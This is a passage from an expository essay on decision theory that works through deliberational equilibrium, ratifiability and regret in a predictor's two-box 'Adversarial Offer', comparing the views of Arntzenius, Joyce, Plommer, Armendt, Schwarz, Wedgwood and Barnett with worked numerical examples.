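He then starts again with the new credences, and stops when a round changes nothing.

For the last step, Arntzenius thinks it most natural to hold fixed the credences in states conditional on acts. For example, the buyer still believes that if he takes B1, there is a 25% chance that it is full. Arntzenius doesn't insist on this and asks only for some definite rule.

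The third step also allows many rules. Harper (1993) explains in *Dynamic Deliberation* that Skyrms imposes two conditions. A rule may raise the credence of an act only if the act's utility is above the status quo, and it must raise the total credence of all the acts whose utility is above the status quo. Skyrms says that such a rule "seeks the good".

In *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, a set of lecture slides on Skyrms's book, Pacuit explains why the agent doesn't just perform the act that looks best after the first calculation. If the agent thinks further reflection might produce information that would change his decision, it would be incoherent to stop. Johnny is in this position at the start, when pushing is worth 8.9.

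### The buyer deliberates

Suppose the buyer begins with a credence of 0.6 that he will buy B1, 0.3 that he will buy B2 and 0.1 that he will decline. (An earlier buyer had the same three numbers as credences about the seller's prediction, which is a different matter.) On the convention adopted above for the seller's errors, B1 is full with probability 0.25 if he buys it, 0.75 if he buys B2 and 0.875 if he declines. So

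P(B1 full) = 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.875 = 0.4625  
P(B2 full) = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.875 = 0.6125

Multiplying by $3 and subtracting the price gives about $0.39 for B1 and $0.84 for B2, while declining is worth $0. The status quo is 0.6 × $0.3875 + 0.3 × $0.8375 + 0.1 × $0, or about $0.48. Only B2 is worth more than the status quo, so only B2 gains credence.

How much it gains depends on the rule. The online simulator *Deliberation Dynamics* (2008) uses one that Skyrms took from the mathematician John Nash. Let C(A) be the amount by which act A exceeds the status quo, or zero if it doesn't. The new credence is

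P′(A) = (k × P(A) + C(A)) / (k + ΣC)

where ΣC adds up these amounts for all the acts, and a larger constant k makes for slower deliberation. With k = 1, the buyer's first rounds go as follows.

| | Credence in B1 | Credence in B2 | Credence in declining | Value of B1 | Value of B2 | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | $0.39 | $0.84 | $0.48 |
| After round 1 | 0.443 | 0.483 | 0.074 | $0.61 | $0.55 | $0.54 |
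| After round 2 | 0.475 | 0.457 | 0.068 | $0.56 | $0.59 | $0.54 |
| After round 3 | 0.464 | 0.473 | 0.063 | $0.58 | $0.56 | $0.53 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

The better buy alternates between the two boxes, by smaller and smaller margins. The credence in declining keeps falling, but slowly, and is still just under 1% after a hundred rounds. Another rule that Skyrms uses multiplies each credence by the act's utility and divides by the status quo. That rule would eliminate declining in the first round, because declining has a utility of zero.

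We can find the limit without running any rounds. At an equilibrium, no act has a utility above the status quo, because its credence would then have to change. The status quo is the average utility of the acts with positive credence, so if none of them is above it, none can be below it either. These acts therefore all have the same utility, and no other act has a higher one.

At most one box is empty, so a buyer who knows this always values at least one of them at $0.50 or more. Declining is worth $0, and an option can have positive credence at an equilibrium only if no other option is worth more. Declining therefore has zero credence in every equilibrium. This holds however accurate the seller is and whatever she predicts when she is wrong.

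That leaves the two boxes. Let b be the credence in B1 and 1 − b the credence in B2. The buyer can't be certain of either, since he would then value the other at $1.25. Both must keep positive credence and have the same utility:

3 × (0.75 − 0.5b) − 1 = 3 × (0.25 + 0.5b) − 1

The only equilibrium is b = 1/2, where each box is worth $0.50. If the seller's mistakes about buyers were always to expect them to decline, the equilibrium credences would be the same, but each box would be worth $0.875.

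A small difference between the boxes barely moves the equilibrium. In the variant from Oesterheld and Conitzer with an extra cent in B1, the deliberator only becomes slightly more confident that he will buy B1, which makes it slightly less likely to be full. The utilities are equal when

1.26 − 1.5b = −0.25 + 1.5b

so b is about 0.503, which matches the ratificationist's setting for his chance device, and each box is then worth $0.505. Each extra dollar in B1 moves the equilibrium by one third, so the bonus would have to reach $1.50 before the buyer could be certain of taking B1 and not regret it.

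### Why there is always an equilibrium

The buyer's equilibrium was easy to find, but Arntzenius claims that every decision with finitely many acts and states has at least one. With three acts, the agent's possible credences form a triangle, where each point is one set of credences and each corner represents certainty about one act. A round of deliberation moves each point to a point in the same triangle. If this map is continuous, a small change in the starting credences makes only a small change in the final ones. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map from a space to itself leaves at least one point unmoved if the space is finite-dimensional, closed and bounded, and contains the line between any two of its points. The triangle meets these conditions, so deliberation leaves some point unmoved, and the credences at that point are in equilibrium.

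It also doesn't matter which rule the agent uses, as long as the rule seeks the good. If some acts have higher expected utility than the status quo, the rule must raise their total credence, so the credences change. If no act does, the rule may not raise any credence, and since credences sum to 1, none can fall. Skyrms's rules therefore all have the same equilibria. Continuity could fail if a predictor reacted abruptly to tiny differences in the agent's credences, but Arntzenius doubts that any physical system could do this.

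Sometimes there are several equilibria, and which one deliberation reaches may depend on where it starts. The nice demon case, with prizes of 1 and 2 and perfect predictions, is an example. If p is the credence in the first act, its utility is p and the utility of the second is 2(1 − p). Certainty of either act is an equilibrium, and so is p = 2/3, where both acts are worth 2/3. An agent who begins with p above 2/3 will end up choosing the first act and getting the smaller prize. Schwarz worries that Skyrms's model can likewise lead to an inferior result when there are several unequal equilibria.

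Arntzenius answers that an ideally rational person would never have the wrong credences to begin with, so she is always in equilibrium. He no longer treats the model of deliberation as a description of her mind, only as a way for us to see that an equilibrium exists. Since her equilibrium no longer depends on a starting point, he can add the condition that no other equilibrium may have a higher utility than the one she is in. With the nice demon, this means she must be certain that she will perform the second act. The condition makes no difference in the Adversarial Offer, which has only one equilibrium.

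### A theory of credences

Arntzenius calls the buyer's even credences a mixed decision. He proposes that a mixed decision is simply a set of credences about one's acts at the end of rational deliberation. He rejects the reading on which the buyer decides to choose at random, with a probability of one half for each box. People rarely have a chance device to which they can hand over a choice, he says, and someone who did have one would face a different problem, with a new option for every setting of the device.

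It follows that decision theory evaluates these credences but not the acts. Johnny is rational if he is about 10% confident that he will push. Whether he then pushes or walks away, the theory doesn't classify his act as rational or irrational. Arntzenius admits that this is "odd, to say the least". He accepts it because it deals with the regret in cases like Johnny's and because it lets him derive a standard result of game theory, the Nash equilibrium. Joyce also thinks that deliberation should end in equilibrium, but he evaluates the act as well.

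The theory requires the buyer to assign a credence of one half to buying each box, but it does not determine which one he should buy. He therefore chooses by some tie-break, such as alphabetical order, and loses $0.25 on average.

He can foresee this loss even while he values each box at $0.50. Each box looks good because it is probably full if he is going to buy the other.

Arntzenius can't reply that the buyer should have declined, because a rational buyer on this theory is certain that he won't decline. Arntzenius can say that the purchase was no mistake because no act is ever a mistake, but that is little help to someone deciding what to do with his dollar.

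His better reply is that losing money predictably doesn't show that an agent is irrational. *No Regrets* defends this with a case in which an evidential theorist predictably loses money. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game Mary must take one of two bets. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. A perfect predictor first tells her whether she will win her bet. Whichever he says, the Red Sox bet then looks $1 better, because it wins $2 instead of $1 or loses $1 instead of $2. If Mary is an evidential theorist, she therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of $0.70 per game. A causal theorist ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and gains an average of $0.70.

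The example shows that evidential theorists can also face predictable losses. But Mary had to take one of the bets, so her loss doesn't explain why a buyer who could keep his dollar should be certain that he will make a losing trade.

### Plommer's objection

Plommer thinks the theory fails even to avoid regret, because it puts the wrong value on a mixed decision. Skyrms values a mixed decision at the status quo, which is the weighted average of what the acts are worth on the agent's current credences. Plommer argues that Arntzenius relies on the same assumption without stating it.

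An animal shelter is sending you two brothers, Tom and Tim, and has tossed a fair coin to decide whether to send cats or dogs. You agree to bet $100 on Tim's species. A bet on either species would be fair. But your friend proposes that you bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat, and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. You are then certain to lose $100, although the average value of the two bets is zero, because Tom's species determines which bet you make and you can infer from it which bet will lose.

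A mixed decision has the same structure if the predictor foresees the act it produces. In one of Plommer's examples, a host puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he foresees the contestant will leave, and she gets a $10 bonus for taking box A. Her equilibrium credence that she will take box A is 11/20, which makes each box worth $55. But if she mixes with these probabilities, she is certain never to get the $100. She gets only the bonus, 11 times in 20, so the mixed decision is worth $5.50. Either box is much better than that, and she will wish she had simply picked one.

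Johnny's case comes out the same way. Plommer uses a slightly different version, in which the credence that the man is a psychopath is 95% given that he pushes and 5% given that he doesn't, and finds that the mixed decision is worth about −4.3. With Arntzenius's own numbers, the mixed decision is worth 10/99 × (−89), or about −9, while pushing for certain and not pushing are each worth 0. One might object that a random process inside Johnny's head has no connection with whether he is a psychopath. Plommer replies that there must be a connection, because the case stipulates that Johnny's pushing is evidence that he is a psychopath.

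Plommer's general proof covers problems with two acts and two states, and the Adversarial Offer has three of each. The objection carries over all the same. Suppose the buyer mixes in any way he likes. Whenever the result is a purchase, the box is full with probability 0.25, so the mixture is worth −$0.25 times the chance that he buys. That is never more than $0. But given any credences at all, at least one box is worth $0.50 or more. Every mixture therefore leaves him wishing that he had just bought a box, and so does declining. At the equilibrium itself the comparison is especially awkward:

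| On the supposition that the buyer mixes evenly | Value |
|---|---|
| Buying B1 for certain | $0.50 |
| Buying B2 for certain | $0.50 |
| Declining | $0 |
| The mixture, valued at the status quo | $0.50 |
| The mixture, valued as Plommer proposes | −$0.25 |

Whether Plommer's figure is right depends on what a state includes. If a state describes only the contents of the boxes, the mixture has an equal chance of producing either purchase in every state, and is worth $0.50. If a state also specifies how the tie-break will turn out, states in which the buyer gets an empty box have a total credence of 0.75, and the mixture is worth −$0.25. The second description seems better for this offer, because the rules exclude any device the seller can't predict, and under the first description the buyer would get a full box half the time, when the rules allow him one only a quarter of the time. Plommer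 accepts the status-quo figure for a predictor who can foresee the probabilities in a mixed decision but not the resulting act, which is why the ratificationist's fair coin was worth $0.50.

Arntzenius can reply that, on his official view, a mixed decision is a set of credences and never something the agent does, so there is nothing to compare with buying B1. Plommer grants this, and also that the equilibrium credences are the ones a rational agent should have. But the theory then no longer does what Arntzenius introduced it to do, because the buyer still has to take a box or leave, and can foresee regretting whichever he does.

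The buyer may also find it hard to go through with a purchase. Plommer observes that if Johnny notices his hand moving towards the button, he should become more confident that he will push it, and any credence above equilibrium makes him want to stop. Similarly, once the buyer is 60% confident that he is taking B1, B1 is worth $0.35 to him and B2 is worth $0.65. To complete the purchase, he must either somehow keep his even credences until the end or take the option he now thinks is worse.

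Schwarz notes that the proof that every problem has an equilibrium also depends on how one values the agent's undecided states. If we replace the status quo with Plommer's figure, the Adversarial Offer has no equilibrium in the required sense. The agent's overall position is never worth more than $0, while some box is always worth at least $0.50, so there is always an act that he should become more confident of performing.

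Arntzenius's rider faces a worse problem if the seller leaves both boxes empty when she predicts that the buyer will decline. A buyer who is certain that he will decline then gives each box only a 0.125 probability of being full, which makes it worth −$0.625, so declining is an equilibrium. The even split between B1 and B2 is still an equilibrium. Valued at the status quo, it is worth $0.50, while declining is worth $0. The rider therefore requires the buyer to be in the equilibrium in which he loses an average of $0.25, even though in the other he would keep his money and regret nothing. With Plommer's figure of −$0.25 for the even split, the rider would favour declining.

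### If deliberation changes what the act indicates

The buyer's calculations all assumed that his choice remains equally good evidence about the boxes however long he thinks. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, drops this assumption for evidential theorists. As such an agent learns more about her own beliefs and desires, her act may give her less and less new evidence about the prediction. Once it gives her none, she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as a causal theorist would.

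Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, applies Huttegger's model to a woman who must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving adds 10 to her utility and the journey subtracts 1. Let s be her credence that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and f her credence that he is there given that she flees. Staying is worth 10s and fleeing is worth 9 − 10f, so they are equal when s + f = 0.9. As she deliberates, she becomes more confident of performing whichever act is better, and s and f move towards each other until her act is no longer evidence of where Death is.

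Khan considers it plausible that s and f move by equal amounts in opposite directions. Their sum then stays constant and determines the outcome. If the sum is above 0.9, the agent ends up certain that she will stay, and if it is below 0.9, she ends up certain that she will flee. If it is exactly 0.9, she keeps her initial credence in fleeing. If Death is right 99% of the time about either city, s is 0.01 and f is 0.99, so the sum is 1 and she stays.

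Arntzenius's causal deliberator, who holds s and f fixed, reaches the same undecided state from any starting point. Khan gives the deliberator's final credence in fleeing as 0.474, but with these payoffs and 99% reliability, the utilities are equal when that credence is about 0.449. The evidential deliberator will agree with the causal one only if s and f change in a particular way and at a particular speed, and Khan regards this reconciliation as forced.

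Arntzenius's theory faces the same difficulty, because he lets the agent use any definite rule for revising credences about the states. If the buyer's choice gradually stopped being evidence about the contents of the boxes as he deliberated, becoming more confident of B1 would no longer make B1 look worse. Unless the boxes were exactly tied, he would end up certain to buy the one that looked fuller. An evidential buyer would have the same problem. He starts out declining, but once his choice gave him no evidence about the boxes, he would value them as a causal theorist does, find one worth at least $0.50 and buy it.

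But neither buyer is justified in concluding that deliberation removes the link. According to Khan, Huttegger accepts that the link can survive deliberation when the predictor knows more than the agent about how the agent decides. The seller is such a predictor, because under the rules of the offer she is right 75% of the time about what the buyer finally does.

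## Joyce: deliberate to equilibrium, then any remaining option is permissible

Arntzenius requires the buyer to have even credences about the two boxes but does not evaluate what he then does. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, accepts this equilibrium and also evaluates the acts. He holds that once deliberation has settled, the agent may choose any act with the highest causal expected utility, even if he is sure to regret it. Plommer, who thinks Arntzenius's mixed decisions fail to avoid regret, tentatively defends Joyce's proposal.

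### Murder Lesion

Joyce was answering Egan, who had used cases like Psycho Johnny's button to argue that causal decision theory gives the wrong advice. In Murder Lesion, you have a gun aimed at a despot named Alfred and care only about whether shooting would make life in your country better. Hitting him is worth 10. Missing is worth −30, because he takes revenge on everyone. Not shooting leaves things as they are, at 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that strengthens the nerve but makes the hand tremble. Of the people with the lesion, 80% bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Of the people without it, only 10% shoot, and they always hit. This gives you the following credences to begin with:

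| | Lesion | No lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Refrain | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

On these credences, shooting has a causal expected utility of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and refraining has a causal expected utility of 0. So shooting seems to be the right choice under causal decision theory. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so an onlooker who sees you shoot expects a utility of about −16.7. Egan thinks that you clearly should refrain, and that the theory is wrong.

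Joyce does not put much weight on that intuition. Psychologists have found many stable and widely shared errors in how people evaluate risks, including a tendency to treat the status quo as safe. Joyce redescribes the case so that Alfred is on his way to murder ten innocent people and shooting is a way to prevent a loss. The differences in utility are the same as before, but some people are no longer comfortable with refraining.

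### Why the first answer is premature

Joyce thinks causal decision theory includes two principles about how an agent should use his credences. Under Current Evaluation, he should always value each act by its causal expected utility on his current credences. Under Full Information, he may act on those values only once his credences incorporate all the freely available evidence relevant to what his acts are likely to cause.

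Joyce illustrates the difference with a blackjack player who has seen one of her two cards, a seven, but hasn't looked at the other. She should stop if her cards total at least 17 and ask for another card if they don't. She works out that her chance of having at least 17 is 0.4, so asking for a card looks better. Her calculation is correct, but she would be foolish to act on it when she could look at her other card first without losing anything.

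In Murder Lesion, the evidence you haven't yet used is the result of your first calculation. You take yourself to be free to do whatever seems best, so when you find that shooting is worth 2, you should become more confident that you will shoot. That is evidence that you have the lesion. If you shot straightaway, you would be making the blackjack player's mistake.

Sometimes the result of the calculation is irrelevant. Suppose a chance device in your brain produces the lesion one time in five at the moment of choice, whatever you prefer. Your inclination to shoot is then no evidence about the lesion, shooting is still worth 2 however long you reflect, and Joyce says you should shoot. Reflection makes no difference in Newcomb's problem either, because taking both boxes is better whatever your credences are. Joyce suspects that causal theorists got into the habit of writing as if only initial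 credences mattered because they developed their theory in response to that problem.

In the original case, you have to keep deliberating, as in Skyrms's model, until the utilities of your acts give you no new information. If L is your credence that you have the lesion, then

U(shoot) = −30L + 10(1 − L) = 10 − 40L

and this equals 0, the value of refraining, when L = 0.25. At any lower credence shooting looks better, so you become more confident that you will shoot, and L rises. At any higher credence the reverse happens. Joyce leaves the exact rule for revising credences open. If your credences in the lesion given each act stay at their initial values of 2/3 and 1/19, you reach equilibrium when your credence that you will shoot is 9/28, or about 0.32.

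Shooting, refraining and every mixture of the two are then worth 0, and Joyce concludes that all of them are permissible: "You can't go wrong in Murder Lesion, whatever you do!" The agent picks one by a coin toss or any other process that doesn't reflect a reason for preferring it.

### Regret that may be mistaken

You also know that you will regret whatever you pick. Ratificationists think this counts against both acts, and Joyce agrees that expected regret often matters. Suppose you are about to eat an extremely hot pepper, and an expert tells you that you will regret it. You have learned something about the pepper that makes eating it worth less to you than not eating it. In Murder Lesion, by contrast, you have already taken the expected regret into account by the time you reach equilibrium, and shooting is still worth as much as refraining.

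Joyce explains that the regret may be mistaken. He calls regret warranted if it would still be appropriate once you knew all the relevant facts about the state of the world. Regret about shooting is warranted if you have the lesion, and regret about refraining if you don't. At equilibrium, you think there is a 25% chance that you have the lesion, in which case you would lose 30 by shooting, and a 75% chance that you don't, in which case you would pass up 10 by refraining. The expected loss is therefore 7.5 for each act. After deciding to shoot, you will think you probably have the lesion, but only because of that decision, and beforehand you don't fully trust that future belief.

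He also argues that a separate penalty for being unratifiable would count the same consideration twice. If we leave mixed acts aside and use the figures above, the present value of shooting is

U(shoot) = 9/28 × (−16.7) + 19/28 × 7.9 = 0

where −16.7 is its value on the supposition that you decide to shoot, and 7.9 its value on the supposition that you decide to refrain. The first term already includes how bad shooting will look once you have decided on it, weighted by how likely you are to decide on it. The ratifiable mixed act doesn't deserve a bonus either. If you suppose that you choose it, your credence in the lesion stays at 0.25, and all your options are still worth 0.

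Joyce disagrees with Arntzenius on three points. Arntzenius finds causal decision theory unsatisfactory because it allows unstable decisions, but Joyce thinks it gives the right answer in these cases. Arntzenius adds a requirement that deliberation end in equilibrium, which Joyce thinks the theory already implies through Full Information. Arntzenius also holds that a rational person can't foresee regretting her decisions, whereas Joyce thinks she should maximize present causal expected utility even if this ever conflicts with avoiding regret.

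### The verdict on the seller's offer

Joyce's paper appeared ten years before Oesterheld and Conitzer's, so the verdict that follows applies his principles but is not one he states himself.

The buyer has only one equilibrium, in which he gives each purchase a credence of one half, values each box at $0.50 and values declining at $0. He may therefore buy B1, buy B2 or use any mixture of the two. He may not decline, even as part of a mixture.

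This is harder to accept than the verdict on Murder Lesion, where Joyce's theory allows someone who thinks it foolish to shoot Alfred to refrain. Here the theory requires even someone who thinks it foolish to buy a box from this seller to buy one, although declining is the only option that does not lose money on average.

Joyce's rule can forbid declining even when declining is ratifiable, since he holds that an agent may choose an unratifiable act when a ratifiable one is available. In the variant where the seller leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will decline, let d be the buyer's credence that he will decline, and suppose he divides the rest evenly between the boxes. Each box is then worth 0.50 − 1.125d dollars. If d starts below 4/9, the boxes look better than declining, d falls to zero, and he must buy. If d starts above 4/9, he ends up certain that he will decline.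 Two buyers who know the same things about the seller can therefore get opposite advice because they started with different expectations about what they would choose.

### The case for accepting the loss

A defender of the verdict can start from Joyce's account of regret. In the original offer, at least one box holds $3 whatever the seller predicted, so a buyer who declines is certain to have passed up a $2 profit. If he buys a box, his equilibrium credence that he should have bought the other one is only 1/2.

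| At equilibrium | Chance that regret is warranted | Amount passed up if it is | Average amount passed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | 50% | $3 | $1.50 |
| Buy B2 | 50% | $3 | $1.50 |
| Decline | 100% | $2 | $2.00 |

The averages differ by $0.50, which is also the difference in causal expected utility. The certainty of warranted regret wouldn't be enough by itself to justify buying. If the boxes cost $2 each, an agent who declined would still be certain to miss a $1 profit, but he should decline because each box would be worth −$0.50 to him. At $1, buying has the higher average, and a friend who could see into the boxes would always tell him to buy one of them.

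The defender can add that the onlooker's figure of −$0.25 doesn't measure what the purchase causes. Causal theorists already say the same about the gap in winnings between people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the richer people who take one. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* uses the same commitments to argue that Egan's button is not a counterexample to the theory.

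Making the seller more accurate doesn't weaken the defence, if Joyce is right about very strong correlations. He imagines that, at equilibrium, 99.9% of people with the lesion shoot and 0.1% of people without it do. If you shoot, you should then be about 99.7% confident that you have the lesion. (Joyce says more than 99.9%, which is slightly too high.) He still thinks you may shoot. People who shoot almost always miss, but people who refrain almost always pass up an excellent opportunity to kill Alfred, and he thinks these risks balance.

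If the seller is right 99.9% of the time, the buyer's even credences still give each box an expected gain of $0.50 after the price, although the onlooker expects him to lose $0.997 of his dollar. He almost always buys an empty box and leaves a full one behind, but a buyer who declines almost always leaves two full ones.

Joyce suspects that people resist his answer in extreme cases because they doubt that the agent is choosing freely. If the agent isn't free, he says, there may be no decision for the theory to get wrong. This reply is weak against a seller whose predictions are right only 75% of the time, since that record gives little reason to doubt that the buyer is choosing freely.

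The comparison with Newcomb's problem is also imperfect, because taking both boxes there is better in every state, whereas buying either of the seller's boxes is better than declining only in some states. The causal theorist is required to buy only if he also commits to averaging over the states with a single set of credences.

Oesterheld and Conitzer give another reason to treat the two losses differently. Any decision theory does worse than some rival in a problem that rewards people for using the rival, so a low payoff doesn't prove much. But the buyer gives the seller money he could have kept, which gives the seller a reason to repeat the offer. They also point out that some of the most influential arguments for maximizing expected utility are Dutch books, which show that a person who does otherwise will accept a series of bets that is sure to lose. They find it odd to rely on such arguments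 to support expected utility and then ignore them elsewhere, although they grant that one might accept expected utility for other reasons.

### What the buyer knows before he pays

Once the buyer has irrevocably chosen B1 and agreed to pay $1 for it, he thinks it holds $0.75 on average, so he would sell it for $0.80.

Joyce would answer that this later valuation uses information the buyer can't have until he has chosen. If the buyer could still revoke the choice, he would switch to B2, then start to prefer B1 again, and so on until he was back at even credences.

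Joyce's approach works better for Murder Lesion than for the offer of the boxes. In Murder Lesion, shooting Alfred brings bad news, and you don't know whether you will get it until you decide. But someone buying a box can foresee his bad news, because it is the same whichever box he buys.

The defender can say that "buying whichever box I end up buying" is not one of the buyer's options. His options are B1, B2 and declining, and each box, considered on its own, is worth $0.50. But Plommer's bets on the two brothers from the animal shelter make this hard to accept, since each bet was fair and the method of choosing between them was still sure to lose. The buyer's tie-break selects the empty box three times in four, and he can avoid relying on it only by declining.

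The tie-break also creates a problem for Full Information. Suppose the buyer remembers that he has always settled ties alphabetically. This evidence is freely available and relevant to what his purchase will cause, so Full Information requires him to use it. He then prefers B2 and is no longer in equilibrium, as one would expect from Skyrms's proof about self-knowledge.

His even credences therefore satisfy Full Information only if he has no free access to a habit that the seller may know well. He is like a blackjack player whose second card only the dealer has seen. Full Information permits her to act without seeing the card, since she can't look at it, but doesn't require her to be wary of a dealer who set the stakes after seeing it.

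### Armendt's simpler theory

Armendt thinks that causal decision theory doesn't need Full Information. What Armendt calls the unadorned theory endorses whichever option has the highest causal expected utility on your current credences, whether or not those credences are in equilibrium. In Murder Lesion, it endorses shooting at first, then refraining once you think you probably have the lesion, then shooting again. Each endorsement is correct for the credences you have at the time.

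Armendt's "Simple Response" to Egan is that he criticises causal decision theory for a recommendation that no longer applies. The theory recommended shooting when you thought you probably didn't have the lesion. Once you believe Egan's objection that shooting will probably make things worse, the theory recommends refraining. Armendt also asks why anyone should trust an intuition that comes from stopping deliberation after one step, when another step would favour shooting again.

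The practical difference from Joyce is small. Armendt allows an agent to act before reaching equilibrium, because deliberation takes time the agent could use for something else, and Full Information doesn't apply when deliberation has a downside. According to Armendt, Joyce would agree that an agent may stop early if the downside of continuing is large enough. Both also think that an agent can rationally do something he knows he will regret. Armendt says that every pure act in an unstable problem would bring regret. This is true of the seller's offer, where the buyer would regret declining too.

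Suppose again that the buyer begins with a credence of 0.6 that he will buy B1, 0.3 that he will buy B2 and 0.1 that he will decline. He values buying B1 at $0.39 and buying B2 at $0.84. If he has to act at once, he must buy B2 according to plain causal decision theory, whereas at equilibrium he may buy either box. Declining is never permissible. If the seller's record holds for people who stop deliberating early, the buyer loses an average of $0.25 no matter when he stops.

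Armendt offers a shortcut for people who recognize that a problem is unstable. Since deliberation would end in a tie, they can just pick. With more than two options, they may first have to exclude any that would not survive to equilibrium. The buyer would have to exclude keeping his dollar. If he forgot this step and picked among all three options with equal probability, he would lose only about $0.17 on average, even against a seller who is right about each option 75% of the time.

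### Schwarz and Neal on avoiding the loss

Schwarz is a causal theorist who also wants deliberation to reach equilibrium, but in *More troublesome sequential choices*, a reply to Oesterheld and Conitzer, he sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right. He thinks their argument is about a theory that uses the agent's credences from before deliberation. On the version he prefers, an option must maximize expected utility at the time of choice, so the buyer is not permitted to decide on either box or on declining, and should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than an evidential theorist, who declines.

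Joyce and Schwarz both think the buyer ends up undecided, but they disagree about what he may then do. Joyce holds that either purchase is permissible because the two are tied. Schwarz still requires an option to look best on the supposition that the agent chooses it, and neither purchase does. If the seller can foresee how the buyer will break the tie, then on Schwarz's view the buyer has no stable state.

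For that case, Schwarz says that declining is intuitively better than buying, but he doesn't derive this from his theory. He also says he could understand someone who held that rationality neither permits nor forbids anything here. A buyer who expected to take a box could then reasonably pay $0.20 beforehand to avoid receiving the offer. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz admits he isn't sure what to say about such problems in general.

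Neal argues that an agent who keeps reversing his choice ends up choosing at random, which suggests a way to avoid the loss without declining. Neal takes a two-stage version of Newcomb's problem from the philosopher Arif Ahmed and adds a button that reverses a tentative choice and a hidden timer that makes the current choice final. The final choice depends on exactly when the agent presses the button, which a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair could affect. Neal argues that nobody could predict the final choice even 80% of the time without simulating the agent's thoughts in detail.

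If the same were true of the buyer, the seller could do no better than guess, and the buyer would gain $0.50 on average by following Joyce's advice. But Joyce allows him to settle the tie however he likes. If he always takes the first box in alphabetical order, a seller who knows this can predict his choice.

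## Theories that compare how unstable each option is

All three of the buyer's options are unratifiable, but to different degrees. B2 looks $1.50 better than B1 if he supposes that he buys B1, and each box looks about $1.63 better than declining if he supposes that he declines. Joyce gives these gaps no weight once deliberation has reached equilibrium, but several other philosophers have built theories around them, because in some unstable problems one mistake is much worse than the other. In Egan's button case, for example, someone who pushes the button has probably killed himself, while someone who doesn't has at most missed a small benefit.

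These theories are meant to recommend leaving the button alone and still taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But most of them recommend buying from the seller, even though declining can't lose money.

### Wedgwood's benchmarks

Wedgwood (2013), in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, starts from a scene in *The Lord of the Rings*. Frodo wishes he lived in better times, and Gandalf replies that people can't choose their times, only what they do in them. Wedgwood applies this to the states in a decision problem. He argues that the agent can't affect whether he is in a lucky or an unlucky state, so only how his options compare within each state matters.

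The theory gives every state K a benchmark b(K) and scores an act by how far it is expected to rise above it:

W(A) = Σ P(K | A) × (u(A, K) − b(K))

The credences are conditional on the act, as in evidential decision theory. Subtracting the benchmark removes any credit an option would get just for being in a state where the options pay well. When there are two options, Wedgwood puts the benchmark halfway between their payoffs in that state.

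In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays $500 more than the halfway point between the two options' payoffs, whatever the opaque box holds, and taking one pays $500 less, so the agent should take both. In the button case, Wedgwood assumes that pushing is worth −100 to a psychopath and 10 to anyone else, that refraining is worth 0, and that only psychopaths push. The benchmark, which is the halfway point, is then −50 for a psychopath and 5 for anyone else. Pushing scores −50 relative to the benchmark and refraining scores −5, so the agent should refrain.

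Wedgwood defends the conditional credences with an analogy to belief. The sentence "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" may well be true, and the evidence may strongly support it, but nobody can believe it and be right. So in deciding what to believe, one should ask how probable a claim is if one supposes that one believes it. Wedgwood thinks one should likewise assess an option by supposing that one chooses it.

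Suppose a predictor who is practically never wrong offers two boxes. If she predicted Left, Left holds $100 and Right holds $120. If she predicted Right, Right holds $500 and Left holds $1,000. Left scores −10 and Right scores −250, so Wedgwood's rule recommends Left, which brings $100, over Right, which would have brought $500. Wedgwood finds this result acceptable but reports that many other philosophers disagree.

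The rule is harder to state for more than two options. The obvious benchmark is the average payoff of all the available options, but an agent always has a huge number of terrible ones, such as giving all his money to a politician he despises. These are about equally bad in every state, so enough of them make the benchmark nearly the same in every state. If the benchmark is exactly the same in every state, the rule agrees with evidential decision theory. In the example with two boxes, adding enough terrible options makes Right the better choice.

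Wedgwood therefore excludes options that the agent is virtually certain he will never choose, and options that are dominated, meaning that another option is better in some states and worse in none. The benchmark is the average payoff of the remaining options. Wedgwood also sketches a more permissive version, in which the benchmark may be the average payoff of any subset of the remaining options. An option is then ruled out only if it comes first on none of these benchmarks, and the process repeats until no more options can be ruled out.

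The theory depends heavily on which options it excludes. Wedgwood wants terrible options to make no difference to a choice between two sensible ones, but he allows a third sensible option to reverse that choice because he thinks the agent is then in a different situation. The theory needs a principled way to distinguish the two cases. It is also unclear why an option should be excluded merely because a rival does equally well in most states and slightly better in one. Game theorists accept some equilibria in which players choose such options.

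Briggs (2010), in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, compares Wedgwood's theory with causal and evidential decision theory. In the paper's voting analogy, each option is both a candidate and a voter. If B looks better than A supposing the agent does A, then A "votes" for B. As Wedgwood explains, a version of Arrow's theorem then applies, which says that no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Wedgwood rejects the condition that if every voter prefers one option to another, the preferred option must rank higher. On Wedgwood's view, only an option's own vote counts in assessing it.

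### Contests between pairs

David Barnett's theory, published in 2022 as *Graded Ratifiability*, avoids benchmarks by comparing options two at a time. In the notation used earlier for ratifiability, let

I(A, B) = U(A | A) − U(B | A)

This is how much better A looks than B on the supposition that the agent does A. It is negative if he would rather have done B. Barnett calls this quantity graded ratifiability, according to Borchert and Spencer (2024), in *Newcomb, Frustrated*. The comparison between the two options is then

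N(A, B) = I(A, B) − I(B, A)

and the agent should prefer A to B if N(A, B) is positive. With two options, this always agrees with Wedgwood's rule, because an act's distance from the halfway point is half its distance from the other act.

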